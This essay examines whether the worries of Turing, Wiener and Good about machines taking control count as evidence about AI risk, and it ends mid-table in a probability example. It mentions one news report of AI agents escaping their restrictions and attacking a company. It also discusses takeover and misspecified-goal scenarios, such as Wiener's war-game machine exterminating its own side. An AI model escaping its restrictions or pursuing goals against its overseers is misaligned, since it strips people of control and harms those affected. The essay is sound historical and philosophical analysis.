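# Whether early computing pioneers' worries count as evidence about AI risk

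## What did the pioneers say, and who quotes them now?

Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good were mathematicians who helped found computing and the study of intelligent machines. Between 1949 and 1965, each wrote or said that machines might one day surpass their makers or escape their control. Campaigners, scholars and journalists now quote those remarks in arguments about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes very great harm, above all by escaping human control. Some think the worries of such able men are a reason to believe in the danger. Others reply that the remarks show only that the idea is old and has long had clever supporters. "Pioneer" here means anyone who helped found computing, cybernetics or AI research before about 1975, including several people who thought the worry foolish.

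### Three men and three sentences

Turing (1912–1954) was the English mathematician who laid down the theory behind the general-purpose computer in 1936. In 1951, while working at the University of Manchester, he gave two radio talks on thinking machines. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May, he imagined a machine that came to think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". People most often quote a sentence from the other talk, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*: "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." Jack Copeland, a philosopher who edited Turing's writings, writes in his introduction to the text that Turing gave this talk on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC Home Service made in Manchester. The archive at King's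 College, Cambridge, dates the typescript only to "c. 1951".

Wiener (1894–1964) taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His best-known sentence comes from *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article that he adapted from a lecture in Chicago the previous December and published in *Science* on 6 May 1960. It concerns a machine too fast for anyone to interrupt once it has started. Whoever uses one, he wrote, should first make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire" rather than a "colorful imitation" of it. His most everyday example was a bottle factory with a program that aims at maximum output. Its owner may go bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped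 months ago.

Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician who worked with Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good famously concluded that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was "docile enough" to explain how people could control it. Some people leave out that condition.

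People date the paper to 1964, 1965 or 1966. According to Good's own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, it grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished it in May 1964. Most people give the year as 1965, as History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* does, and a few give 1966. A writer in Gizmodo remarked that people rarely leave Good's argument out of a discussion of AI and the "singularity", a common name for the moment when machine intelligence pulls far ahead of ours.

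### What "AI risk" means now

In the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, researchers and public figures called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction is the most extreme outcome, but much of the argument concerns takeover, in which machines gain lasting control of human affairs. Takeover doesn't require a robot army or machines that hate anyone.

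The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, described a less dramatic way to lose control of AI in a September 2026 report, which NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years* summarises. People hand more and more critical tasks to AI systems, which come to act faster than organisations can respond and to devise strategies that institutions can't properly evaluate. Nobody then has any real control, even if a person still formally approves the decisions. Wiener based much of his 1960 argument on the same gap in speed.

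But AI risk includes more than takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists takeover as one challenge among many, alongside highly destructive technologies and the concentration of power. The computer scientist Peter Denning rejects the idea of takeover but still thinks the machines are dangerous. According to the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина (in *ИИ никогда не станет человеком*), he blames Turing in his 2026 book *Turing's Mistake* for fixing developers on the impossible goal of a mind without a body, and he expects chaos from autonomous machines of low intelligence. Denning could accept Wiener's warning about mistaken purposes without accepting Good's intelligence explosion, so it matters which pioneer someone quotes, and about which danger.

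### The quotations in the hands of the worried

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had surveyed AI researchers, and 67.5 percent of those who answered put superintelligence more than 25 years away. In a reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2016) pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about danger. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* Etzioni was attacking, had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about it. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

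Dafoe and Russell wrote that those who have pointed to the risks include "such luminaries as Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I.J. Good, and Marvin Minsky" (Minsky was one of the founders of AI research). They used the list to answer Etzioni, who had treated a distant danger as if it were no danger. All four saw a risk, but as far as Dafoe and Russell knew, none had ever called superintelligence imminent. Their last paragraph returns to Wiener. The risk, they explain, doesn't require a malevolent consciousness, because it comes from setting loose an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives. They credit Wiener with stating this problem clearly in 1960 and add that "we still have not solved it". This slightly modernises Wiener, who did expect more capable machines to bring the danger nearer, but also insisted that a machine could outrun its makers simply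 by being quicker, without exceeding their intelligence.

In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog, 2012) used the old texts more like a historian. He compiled a timeline, from 1863 to 1993, of arguments that AI might bring catastrophe, and matched each entry to an idea. Turing's 1951 talk is listed for the idea that machine takeover would quickly follow machine intelligence. Good has several entries, beginning in 1959, when he wrote that an "explosion" would follow once a machine could design a better one. His 1970 entry is about why switching off the power may not work. On Muehlhauser's reading, the mathematician John von Neumann came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1949. The timeline includes novelists and playwrights as well as scientists. Wiener is oddly missing, although Muehlhauser called the list incomplete.

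Muehlhauser also concluded from this history that the ideas did not arrive all at once in the minds of "a Few Great Men". One reader, Wei Dai, doubted that the exercise had been worth the time, since knowing who first had an idea hardly helps anyone decide what to do now. Muehlhauser answered that the history can reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people estimate how often thinkers reach such conclusions independently. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, guessed that it had a more modest use, showing casual visitors that publications on the subject go back many decades.

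PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems, readily cites famous figures. Its *Quotes* page shows portraits and sayings, with Turing at the top, captioned "Father of Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence". It describes Good as a cryptologist who worked with Turing. The page also includes Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who predicted in 1863 that machines would become supreme, and the present-day figures Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Eliezer Yudkowsky. PauseAI ends Turing's sentence at "take control", just before he mentions Butler's novel *Erewhon*, a detail that matters for judging how seriously he meant it.

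PauseAI's home page, *Don't let AI companies gamble with our future*, shortens the quotation further. It includes only Turing's words "... we should have to expect the machines to take control", with the caption "Inventor of the modern computer". This omits "at some stage", "therefore", and all the reasoning that led him to the conclusion.

Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" is better known than his paper. In September 2026 more than twenty researchers, including Hinton, Bengio and scientists at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, warned governments of an "intelligence explosion", as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. Good meant that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. The researchers mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less, according to the Romanian outlet HotNews.ro (in *„Nașii AI” sunt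 îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*). Their version is about the pace of research, which an observer can at least try to measure. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner also used the phrase at a summit in India the next month, as NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) records.

Few people who use the phrase seem to have read the source. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (November 2026), Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, wrote that he had only ever seen the paper cited for a single paragraph. When he read the rest, he found that the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

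Quotations also lose accuracy as people repeat them. *Οδύσσεια 2026*, a Greek opinion piece published by Dnews in September 2026, attributes Turing's lines about feeble human powers and machines in control to a 1948 report to Britain's national measurement laboratory. He said them on the radio about three years later. The columnist puts them beside a gloomy remark by Minsky, then turns to that summer's news that AI agents from OpenAI had escaped their restrictions and attacked the company Hugging Face. A reader could easily conclude that Turing had predicted something similar in an official document.

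### The quotations in the hands of the sceptics

Pessimists Archive, a project that collects past "hysteria, technophobia, and moral panic" over new technology, uses Wiener as an example in an essay that reached a wider public through Freethink as *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. The essay treats him as a pioneer whose work laid the foundations of the present boom, and his credentials matter to its argument because the press of 1960 deferred to them. Newspapers presented him as a better-educated Samuel Butler. The essay casts Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who told the public that a machine is not a genie and has no will, as the unglamorous voice of sense. It closes by drawing a parallel with Hinton and Yudkowsky: "Wiener's prophecies didn't come true", any more than Butler's had, but people are again claiming that this time is different.

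That verdict fits some of what Wiener wrote better than the rest. He predicted mass unemployment and an industrial revolution of great cruelty, and one can ask whether these came about. But the essay also quotes his remark that machines will do what we ask of them and not what we ought to have asked, which sets no date for coming true. Pessimists Archive leaves out his sentence about "the purpose put into the machine", which has no date either. The essay also grants that, three-quarters of a century later, "the concerns and debates remain the same", which makes it hard to say that Wiener lost the debate.

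Critics treat Good more bluntly. SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good* is an entry in an anonymous online list of failed forecasts, so it is evidence of little beyond how critics use him. The entry relies on a sentence that advocates seldom quote, in which Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. It treats the matter as settled because he made the prediction in 1965, the machine was due in 2000, and it did not arrive.

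The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), used Turing to argue against alarm about AI. She granted that his broadcasts had added to the consternation of the time, but she read them as gently mocking people who feared the machines. She also complained that present-day pundits overstate how far AI has come since his day. If she is right, the Turing quotation at the top of PauseAI's page was meant as a joke.

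### What a quotation can support

The same few lines serve all these people, and they want different things from them. A quotation from a pioneer can support any of three claims:

(a) The worry is neither new nor confined to cranks.

(b) The worry is probably right, because able people held it.

(c) The pioneers left an argument, and readers should judge it on its merits.

One genuine quotation is enough to establish claim (a), a historical claim that counts against the idea that film studios or AI companies made up the fear. Nesov's casual visitor needs nothing more. Sceptics can accept the claim without giving up their position. Pessimists Archive accepts it in its headline, then treats the age of the worry as a reason to criticise it.

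Turing's sentence alone isn't enough to conclude that machines probably will take control, as claim (b) requires. We also need to know whether he was serious, whether he knew anything relevant about how such machines would behave, whether whoever chose the quotation passed over pioneers who disagreed, and whether his other forecasts had turned out well. The captions on PauseAI's pages rely on claim (b), since they give the man's titles, which don't strengthen his reasoning. Etzioni relied on the same kind of claim to argue the opposite. According to his article's subtitle, readers who asked "the people who should really know" would find few who believed in the threat. The list of failed forecasts is also an objection to (b), and a fair one as far as it goes, because a witness's record affects how far we should trust him.

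Claim (c) shouldn't depend on who wrote the passage, and one way to test this is to imagine the passage is anonymous. Good's paragraph would lose almost nothing. He argues there that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task would be able to design a better machine, and neither his war service nor his wrong date for the first such machine affects whether that step is sound. The fragment on PauseAI's home page would lose everything, because without Turing's name it is only an assertion that machines will take control. Anyone making claim (c) therefore has to quote more than fits on a poster and can't rely on the pioneer's reputation.

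People shift from one claim to another without noticing, often within a page. Dafoe and Russell's list of luminaries establishes (a), but a reader inclined to trust luminaries will take it as establishing (b). Their closing sentence about Wiener is a case of (c), since it points to a problem he stated and raises the question of whether anyone has solved it.

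## Did the pioneers mean their remarks as warnings?

A person's statement is evidence only for what that person meant to assert. If Turing was joking when he spoke of machines taking control, his eminence gives us no reason to expect that. A view that someone later dropped raises a similar problem. Turing was certainly being funny, Wiener described the danger differently in different years, and Good wrote his famous paper to urge people to build an ultraintelligent machine.

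### Turing's sentence in its passage

Turing opened *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory* by saying he would question the commonplace that nobody can make a machine think for him, and for most of the talk he did so earnestly. He argued that people could build machines that would "simulate the behaviour of the human mind very closely", mistakes included, by starting with a fairly simple machine and educating it. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would type remarks to it and press one key for pleasure and another for pain. The machine would remember everything it had said and done, and would look up how similar choices had turned out. Turing also wanted a random element, so that experience would not wholly determine the machine's behaviour.

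Turing mentioned machines taking control only in the last paragraph, where his tone changed. He asked his listeners to assume, "for the sake of argument", that such machines were a genuine possibility, and to consider the consequences of building them. He expected great opposition, unless religious toleration had come a long way since Galileo. Intellectuals would object because they feared for their jobs, but they would probably be mistaken, since they would have plenty to do keeping their own intelligence up to the machines' standard. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would never die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore" we should have to expect them to take control, in the way Samuel Butler mentions in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872).

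Turing's phrase "for the sake of argument" applies only to the assumption that the machines are possible, which he had spent the rest of the talk arguing for. He was asking sceptical listeners to grant something he already believed. Quoting the sentence without the phrase still leaves out something that matters, because the phrase looks like a disclaimer. He hedged the step from possible machines to machines in control only as people ordinarily hedge an opinion ("it seems probable", "at some stage"). Unless his whole paragraph is a joke, he accepted both the premise and the inference, and so the conclusion.

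The other broadcast, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, has no such framing. Turing said that even if we kept the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He noted that pigs or rats might in theory supersede us as well, but that this doesn't trouble anyone because we expect it to take millions of years if it happens at all. "But this new danger is much closer", he went on. If it came, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, and it was "certainly something which can give us anxiety". He said that speakers on the subject usually offer a grain of comfort by naming some human trait that no machine could imitate, but that he had no such comfort to offer.

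### Mockery, or irony with a point

Several people who know Turing's work well do not take these passages at face value. Copeland, who edited them, called them "comic-strip stuff". Proudfoot argues that Turing was gently mocking the fearful, and *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2018 blog post from Oxford University Press, makes a similar case more fully. It describes how newspapers of the late 1940s warned that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control", and how one found the pilot model of Turing's own computer nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. It presents Turing as "a voice of sanity" amid this hysteria, satirising optimists and pessimists alike. On this view, the undying machines that sharpen one another's wits are a parody of the pessimists, and the mention of *Erewhon* signals irony.

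Some of this is plausible. The passages are funny, and Turing is teasing intellectuals when he tells them they will be kept busy trying to keep up with the machines. But the evidence for the larger claim is poor. The writer treats Turing's citation of *Erewhon* as the signal that his remark about the pig and the rat was ironic, but the two came in different broadcasts. The writer also stops quoting just before Turing says that the machine danger is much closer, so readers never learn that he mentioned the animals to draw a contrast. Later the writer reports that Turing called the prospect of machines superseding humans "remote", and leaves out "but not astronomically remote". These cuts make Turing sound more relaxed than he was, whereas PauseAI's make him sound surer of disaster.

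Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, explains the humour differently. He thinks Turing used irony as a method because he was defending an unpopular idea against people with more authority. In June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, gave a lecture against thinking machines, complaining that the idea lent itself to harmful political dogmas and eroded religious belief. *The Times* picked out his claim that no machine would write a sonnet out of emotions it had felt. Turing told the paper that he saw no reason a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He added that a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine.

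People remembered Turing's joke, and within a fortnight the *British Medical Journal* said that he probably hadn't meant the remark to be taken too seriously. But the joke accompanied a more startling claim that he plainly did mean. Denis Williams, who had known Turing at Cambridge, recalled that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". Readers who take a joke as proof that Turing didn't mean the sentence next to it will often misread him.

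Turing's reference to *Erewhon* also seems less like a joke given his history with the novel. His mother recalled that he was particularly fond of it in his late teens, and thought it had possibly started him thinking about building an intelligent machine. He listed its chapters on machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Butler was a satirist, but Turing uses the idea from those chapters, that machines might evolve as a species does and displace people, in both broadcasts. In June 1949, a Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, wrote to *The Times* urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme, and suggested that people would need to guard themselves against hostile machines, as Butler's Erewhonians did. When Turing named the novel on the radio about two years later, he may have been answering critics like Trethowan, though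 nobody has shown that he had the letter in mind.

Gonçalves's best evidence is that Turing made much the same point every year from 1947 to 1951. In a 1948 report, Turing listed objections to intelligent machinery. One was an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, which he thought intellectuals shared because "they have more to lose". Another was the religious feeling that trying to build such machines was "a sort of Promethean irreverence". He called both purely emotional and said they needed no refutation. In 1950 he renamed the first the "Heads in the Sand" objection, which held that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think.

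Turing was mocking people who let their dread of a prospect decide whether they believed it possible. One can laugh at them and still think it is coming. In fact, the joke depends on this, since burying one's head in the sand is only foolish if something is coming. To read Turing as a debunker of AI fears, one must assume he thought the prospect itself absurd, and nothing in either broadcast suggests that he did.

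Gonçalves goes much further. He thinks Turing had a kind of utopia in mind, in which intelligent machines would overtake the intellectuals and turn them into ordinary people. In this utopia, private individuals would own the machines and bring them up like children, which would spread power more widely. Max Newman, Turing's colleague, remembered him imagining proud owners who repeated the funny things their machines had said that morning, as parents do with a little boy. Turing also ended his 1950 paper hoping that machines would eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields, so he clearly wanted the work to go ahead.

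The broadcasts don't contain the utopia that Gonçalves attributes to Turing. Turing said that intellectuals would probably keep their work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he looked forward to their demotion. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* the whole species would feel humbled, and in the other talk control passes to the machines, with no suggestion that ordinary people get any of it. Turing's teasing of intellectuals varies a little between printed texts. In the version that Gonçalves quotes, they will also be busy working out "what the machines were trying to say", words missing from the text that a philosophy journal printed in 1996. Gonçalves makes a good case that Turing was serious about the possibility of machines taking control and didn't simply dread it, but his account of what Turing hoped to gain from it is an interesting conjecture.

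### Wiener's changing account of the danger

Nobody disputes that Wiener was serious. But over some fifteen years he gave different accounts of where the danger lay, so people who quote him can choose the account that suits them.

Wiener wrote his most alarming lines in 1949, in an essay called "The Machine Age". *The New York Times* planned to publish it but mishandled the job, and the essay lay among papers at MIT for about six decades. In the excerpts that Vice later reprinted, he considers machines that learn from experience and change their behaviour. Each degree of independence we give such a machine, he wrote, is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". He warned that once the genie was out of its bottle it would not go back by itself, and that we had no reason to expect it to wish us well. People could be humble and live well with the machines' help, or be "arrogant and die".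 Wiener wrote the essay for a newspaper, so he meant it as a public warning, but the public didn't see it in 1949.

Within about three years Wiener sounded quite different. Arthur Samuel (1981), the IBM researcher who had played down Wiener's fears in 1960, drafted comments on Wiener's paper "The Future of Automatic Machinery", which Samuel dated to 1952 and much preferred to Wiener's later work. According to the passages Samuel copied out, Wiener thought the machine stood at "a much lower level of organization and complexity" than a human being. Its dangers were therefore not those of "an independent will" but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener thought the age of the machine might be one of the greatest periods of prosperity and culture if people kept their primacy over their means of production.

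By 1960, in the *Science* article with the bottle factory and the purpose put into the machine, Wiener was worried again. He now feared a machine that acts too fast for anyone to step in and pursues a goal its owner has described badly, rather than the genie of 1949. Such a machine needs no will of its own and no ill feeling towards anyone, so the article is compatible with the most reassuring sentence in the calm paper, but Wiener had changed his mind about whether a machine without a will is safe.

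The fullest version is in Wiener's short book *God and Golem, Inc*, whose preface is dated August 1963. Among the old tales of magic it discusses is the fisherman and the jinni, in which the released spirit has resolved to kill whoever frees him. This is the ill-disposed genie of 1949. Wiener thought W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" took the lesson to its logical end. In that story, a couple wish on a charm for £200. A man from their son's employer then tells them that their son has died in an accident at the factory and that the company is offering them £200. The magic is literal-minded rather than malicious: "it grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for".

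Wiener expected learning machines to behave in the same way. A machine set to win a war game under some conventional definition of victory would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless that side's survival was written into the definition. He thought this was worse than an ordinary mistake because people usually get what they want by checking each stage against their expectations themselves and turning back if it looks wrong. If a designer builds that feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, people lose the chance to turn back. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree.

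When Wiener mentioned a danger to the human race that is "remote but terminal" in the book, he was discussing fail-safe devices, which ensure that equipment breaks down harmlessly. They were then the fashionable answer to the risk of accidental atomic war. He objected that they help only against dangers people have already recognised, and gave a remote but terminal danger as an example of one that nobody recognises in time. The phrase could easily be misquoted as his forecast for AI, but he did not claim that machines would bring the danger about. In the same book he called the machine "far less complicated than man" and estimated that a computer with the powers of a brain would fill a fair-sized office building. He still held the belief behind his calm paper, that machines were much simpler than people, but no longer found it reassuring.

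A few weeks before Norbert Wiener died, U.S. News & World Report asked him about the danger of computers much as an interviewer might today. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, published on 24 February 1964, he agreed that there was "definitely" a danger of computers getting the upper hand if people didn't take a realistic attitude, and said that it lay in intellectual laziness. If man turned out to be less smart than the machine, he said, "that isn't our being assassinated by the machine. That will be suicide." He said machines would certainly not come to learn more than man for a long time, "if ever", and that talk of thinking robots taking over the earth was science fiction unless people got into the habit of leaving everything to "Tin Mike".

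Advocates and sceptics could each find a useful quotation in that interview, but the two halves of Wiener's answer are consistent. He thought that machines would not seize control but that people might well hand it over, which is close to the gradual loss of control that the Alan Turing Institute described in 2026. He also told the interviewer that the military needed a system that would work out what would happen if someone pressed the nuclear button in many different circumstances and, above all, would tell people when not to press it.

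### Good's survival and extinction

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report for IBM, Good (1959) wrote that the "explosion" might end in "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good was therefore treating human extinction as a possible result of a design mistake six years before his widely cited 1965 paper.

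Three years later, Good (1962) was optimistic. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he expected machines to take over the hardest problems of science and medicine. If people "motivated" them properly, they could also give useful political advice, which would be needed to make up for the overpopulation and unemployment the machines had caused. A selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead. Because rival machines might come into conflict, he thought there should eventually be only one, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, the two could confer by satellite and would presumably decide to merge. "Oracles of the world unite!", he wrote. He thought the world would at last have an effective *deus ex machina*, and that it would be worth its price.

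It's a playful essay, and a reader might wonder, as with Turing, how much of it Good meant. The 1965 paper removes most of that doubt. Good began it by declaring that the survival of man "depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, attributes this to Good's belief that the arms race and the other problems of the age were too complex for human minds alone. Barrat also quotes a passage in which Good predicted that people would fear and respect such machines, "and perhaps even" love them. Good added that such remarks might seem fanciful to some readers, but seemed very real and urgent to him.

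Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell us how to control it appears in a paper that recommends building the machine soon. He knew the condition might fail, and he offered no way of meeting it himself. He was acknowledging a danger, but quoting the condition alone as his warning makes him sound as if he opposed building the machine.

Barrat reports that Good later did something close to that. After Good died in 2009, Barrat visited Blacksburg, Virginia, and asked Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend of thirty years, whether Good had ever talked about the intelligence explosion. She recalled that he had changed his mind about it, and found among his papers a short biography he had written in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. Good had sent it in, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thought that probably only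 Pendleton knew it existed.

In that document, Good wrote about himself in the third person. He quoted his sentence about the survival of man, attributed it to the Cold War, and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that we cannot prevent the machines from taking over, because of international competition, and that "we are lemmings". He added that man would probably construct the *deus ex machina* in his own image.

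Both the document and Pendleton's recollection reach the public only through Barrat, who was pleased to find that Good had come to share his opinion. When the New Statesman (2023) reported that Good had "radically altered his stance", it was quoting the same text, so its article isn't separate evidence. But Pendleton mentioned the change of mind before she found the paper, and Barrat gives the occasion, the recipient and the wording, so anyone with access to Good's papers or the society's files could check the document. The content also sounds like Good, who had used the phrase *deus ex machina* for the same purpose in 1962, in a book that few people would think to imitate.

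The report is probably accurate, but it supports a weaker claim than "Good concluded that AI would kill us all". Good wrote that he "suspects" the word should be "extinction". He was firmer about takeover, and the reason he gave was political. In 1962 he had relied on the United Nations, and on a friendly merger of the American and Russian machines, to keep the peace. By 1998 he seems to have lost faith in this. The lines Barrat quotes don't indicate that he had found a flaw in his argument for an intelligence explosion.

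### What each man can fairly be cited for

Turing believed that people could build thinking machines, that these machines would soon outstrip us once they got going, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. A writer can cite him for all of that, provided the quotation keeps *Erewhon* and "for the sake of argument" or the writer explains them. He also said explicitly that the prospect could give us anxiety. He did not say that the machines would harm anyone, and he proposed no precaution apart from his remark about switching off the power. Unlike PauseAI, which wants a halt, Turing was urging people in 1950 to get on with the work.

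Wiener comes closest to giving a warning in the ordinary sense, because he told people what to do. He said they should make sure a machine's goal is one they really want, keep the means to interrupt it, and not leave decisions to it out of laziness or cowardice. He held that view from 1960 until his death, and it is the better one to cite. His 1949 line about defiance is more quotable, but it doesn't represent his considered opinion. He contradicted it in print within a few years, and at the end of his life he described a robot takeover as science fiction.

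Quotations from Good need dates because his views appear to have changed. "Good warned in 1965 that machines would escape our control" misrepresents him, since he thought then that humanity needed an ultraintelligent machine to survive and mentioned control as a condition. His 1959 sentence about utopia or extermination is better evidence of worry, because it shows that he took the danger seriously while he was still hopeful. The 1998 note appears to record a real change of view, but anyone citing it should mention that it comes from an unpublished biography quoted by Barrat.

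## When is a founder's opinion evidence, and when is citing it a fallacy?

People who quote the pioneers, even fairly, often hear that a claim isn't true just because a famous man believed it. Assuming otherwise is called an appeal to authority. They also hear that nobody need take the fear of machines seriously because it comes from a Victorian satire and a century of science fiction. Dismissing an idea because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. But an expert's opinion sometimes does give us a reason to believe something, and so does the history of a belief.

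### Authority and origin

An appeal to authority supports a claim by citing a respected person or expert who believes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, this is an error when the person is not an authority on the subject, as when a celebrity endorses a product, or when authorities disagree and someone relies on just some of them. People who cite the pioneers risk both errors. Turing was an authority on computing machines, but that may not make him an authority on how they will affect us. Arthur Samuel, who was as much a pioneer as Wiener, dismissed the fears, so anyone who quotes only the worried pioneers is relying on just one side of a disagreement among authorities.

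*Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a reference book on bad arguments, defines the fallacy as arguing for a conclusion solely from its origin. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, a page from a logic textbook, gives the example of someone who insists that a senator's reasons must be faulty because she got the idea from a dream. Where she got the idea doesn't matter if her reasons are good.

Klement (2002) reports in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that textbook writers disagree about what counts as a genetic fallacy. Some include any judgement of a belief by its causes, while others include only attempts to discredit one. He notes that the usual explanation, that an idea's origin has no bearing on its merits, should apply to supporting a belief as well as discrediting it. "Turing believed it, so it's true" would then be as bad as "Butler made it up, so it's false".

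Klement thinks the origins of a belief sometimes matter. Suppose someone with good eyesight believes that the cat is on the mat because he looked, in daylight and from a few feet away. Knowing this gives us excellent reason to think the cat is there. The history of a belief supports it if the fact itself caused the belief, or if the person used a method that yields true beliefs much more often than false ones.

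Turing had not seen machines take control, so his expectation can't have come about in the way the belief about the cat did. But Klement also allows for a belief that arises from some other fact that makes the claim likely. An astronomer, for example, predicts an eclipse next century from how the earth and moon are moving now. Turing knew how a general-purpose computer works and had thought hard about how to teach one, and he based his belief that machines could learn, and might outstrip us, on that knowledge. It's much less clear what he knew that made it likely they would then take control. In the broadcasts he connected the two claims with little more than a reference to *Erewhon*. It is therefore fair to take the founders' word seriously on what machines might become able to do, but shakier to do so on who would end up in charge.

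The sceptic who says "it comes from satire and science fiction, so ignore it" has a harder task. To show from a belief's origin that it is false, the sceptic would need to show that people who form beliefs that way are usually wrong, not just that the method is unreliable. Klement's example is the magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is right half the time. If we learn that someone got a belief from an eight-ball, we lose a reason for accepting it, but the claim is as probable as it was before we heard of that person's belief.

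Novelists pick futures that make good stories, which isn't a reliable way to find the truth, but they don't systematically pick false ones either. Klement mentions one exception, an astrologer's very detailed prediction about someone's life. A novel's plot is similar, since almost any story with that much detail will fail to come true. The sceptic can fairly use this against a detailed scenario with robot armies and a date, but the claim that people might lose control of very capable machines is too general to dismiss in this way.

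The remark about science fiction does have a proper use. Klement points out that we often argue from the best explanation of why someone believes a thing. He imagines feeling sure that Athens will host the 2004 Olympics without remembering how he learned it. If the best explanation is a forgotten news report, he has reason to trust his conviction. People who cite the founders likewise assume that such able men worried because they had noticed something about the machines. That inference fails if there is a better explanation for the worry. Turing had been fond of *Erewhon* since his teens, Wiener kept returning to genies and magic charms, and both wrote while newspapers were comparing computers to the atom bomb. If these influences would have made them worry whatever the machines were like, their worry is little evidence about machines.

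Klement observes that replies of this kind can look almost exactly like the textbook fallacy. They are legitimate because the other side made a claim about where the belief came from. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* makes the same distinction between testimony and argument. A known liar's testimony deserves little credit, but his lying doesn't affect whether his argument is valid. So "That's out of a novel" is a reasonable reply to "Turing believed it", but it doesn't address the argument in Good's paragraph about machines that design better machines.

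The sceptic's explanation has some support in Wiener's case, because he wrote about the genie in 1949, before his bottle factory example of 1960. But people often meet an idea in a story and later find a reason for it. By 1960 Wiener had worked out that a fast machine with a badly described goal removes the chance to turn back, and a reader can check that reasoning without relying on the story.

### What one worried pioneer is worth

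Testimony can count for a little or a lot, and probability theory offers a way to keep track. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update, we multiply:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the ratio of the chance that something is true to the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9.

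The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that people will lose control of advanced AI. Suppose also that a man in Turing's position would have a 40 percent chance of voicing worry if the danger is real and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so his worry raises the reader's odds from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18 percent.

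The weight of Turing's worry depends on both of the reader's guesses, how likely he was to worry if there was a danger and how likely he was to worry if there wasn't. If thinking machines are so unnerving that 40 percent of clever people would worry either way, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 10 percent. Someone who blames *Erewhon* for the worry is in effect saying that Turing was just as likely to worry if there was no danger.

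Three more pioneers might share the worry, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If all four reached their opinions independently, the ratios multiply to 16, and the reader's probability rises from 10 percent to 64 percent. If the other three copied the first, it stays at 18 percent.

| Invented case | Combined ratio | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pioneer's opinion | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
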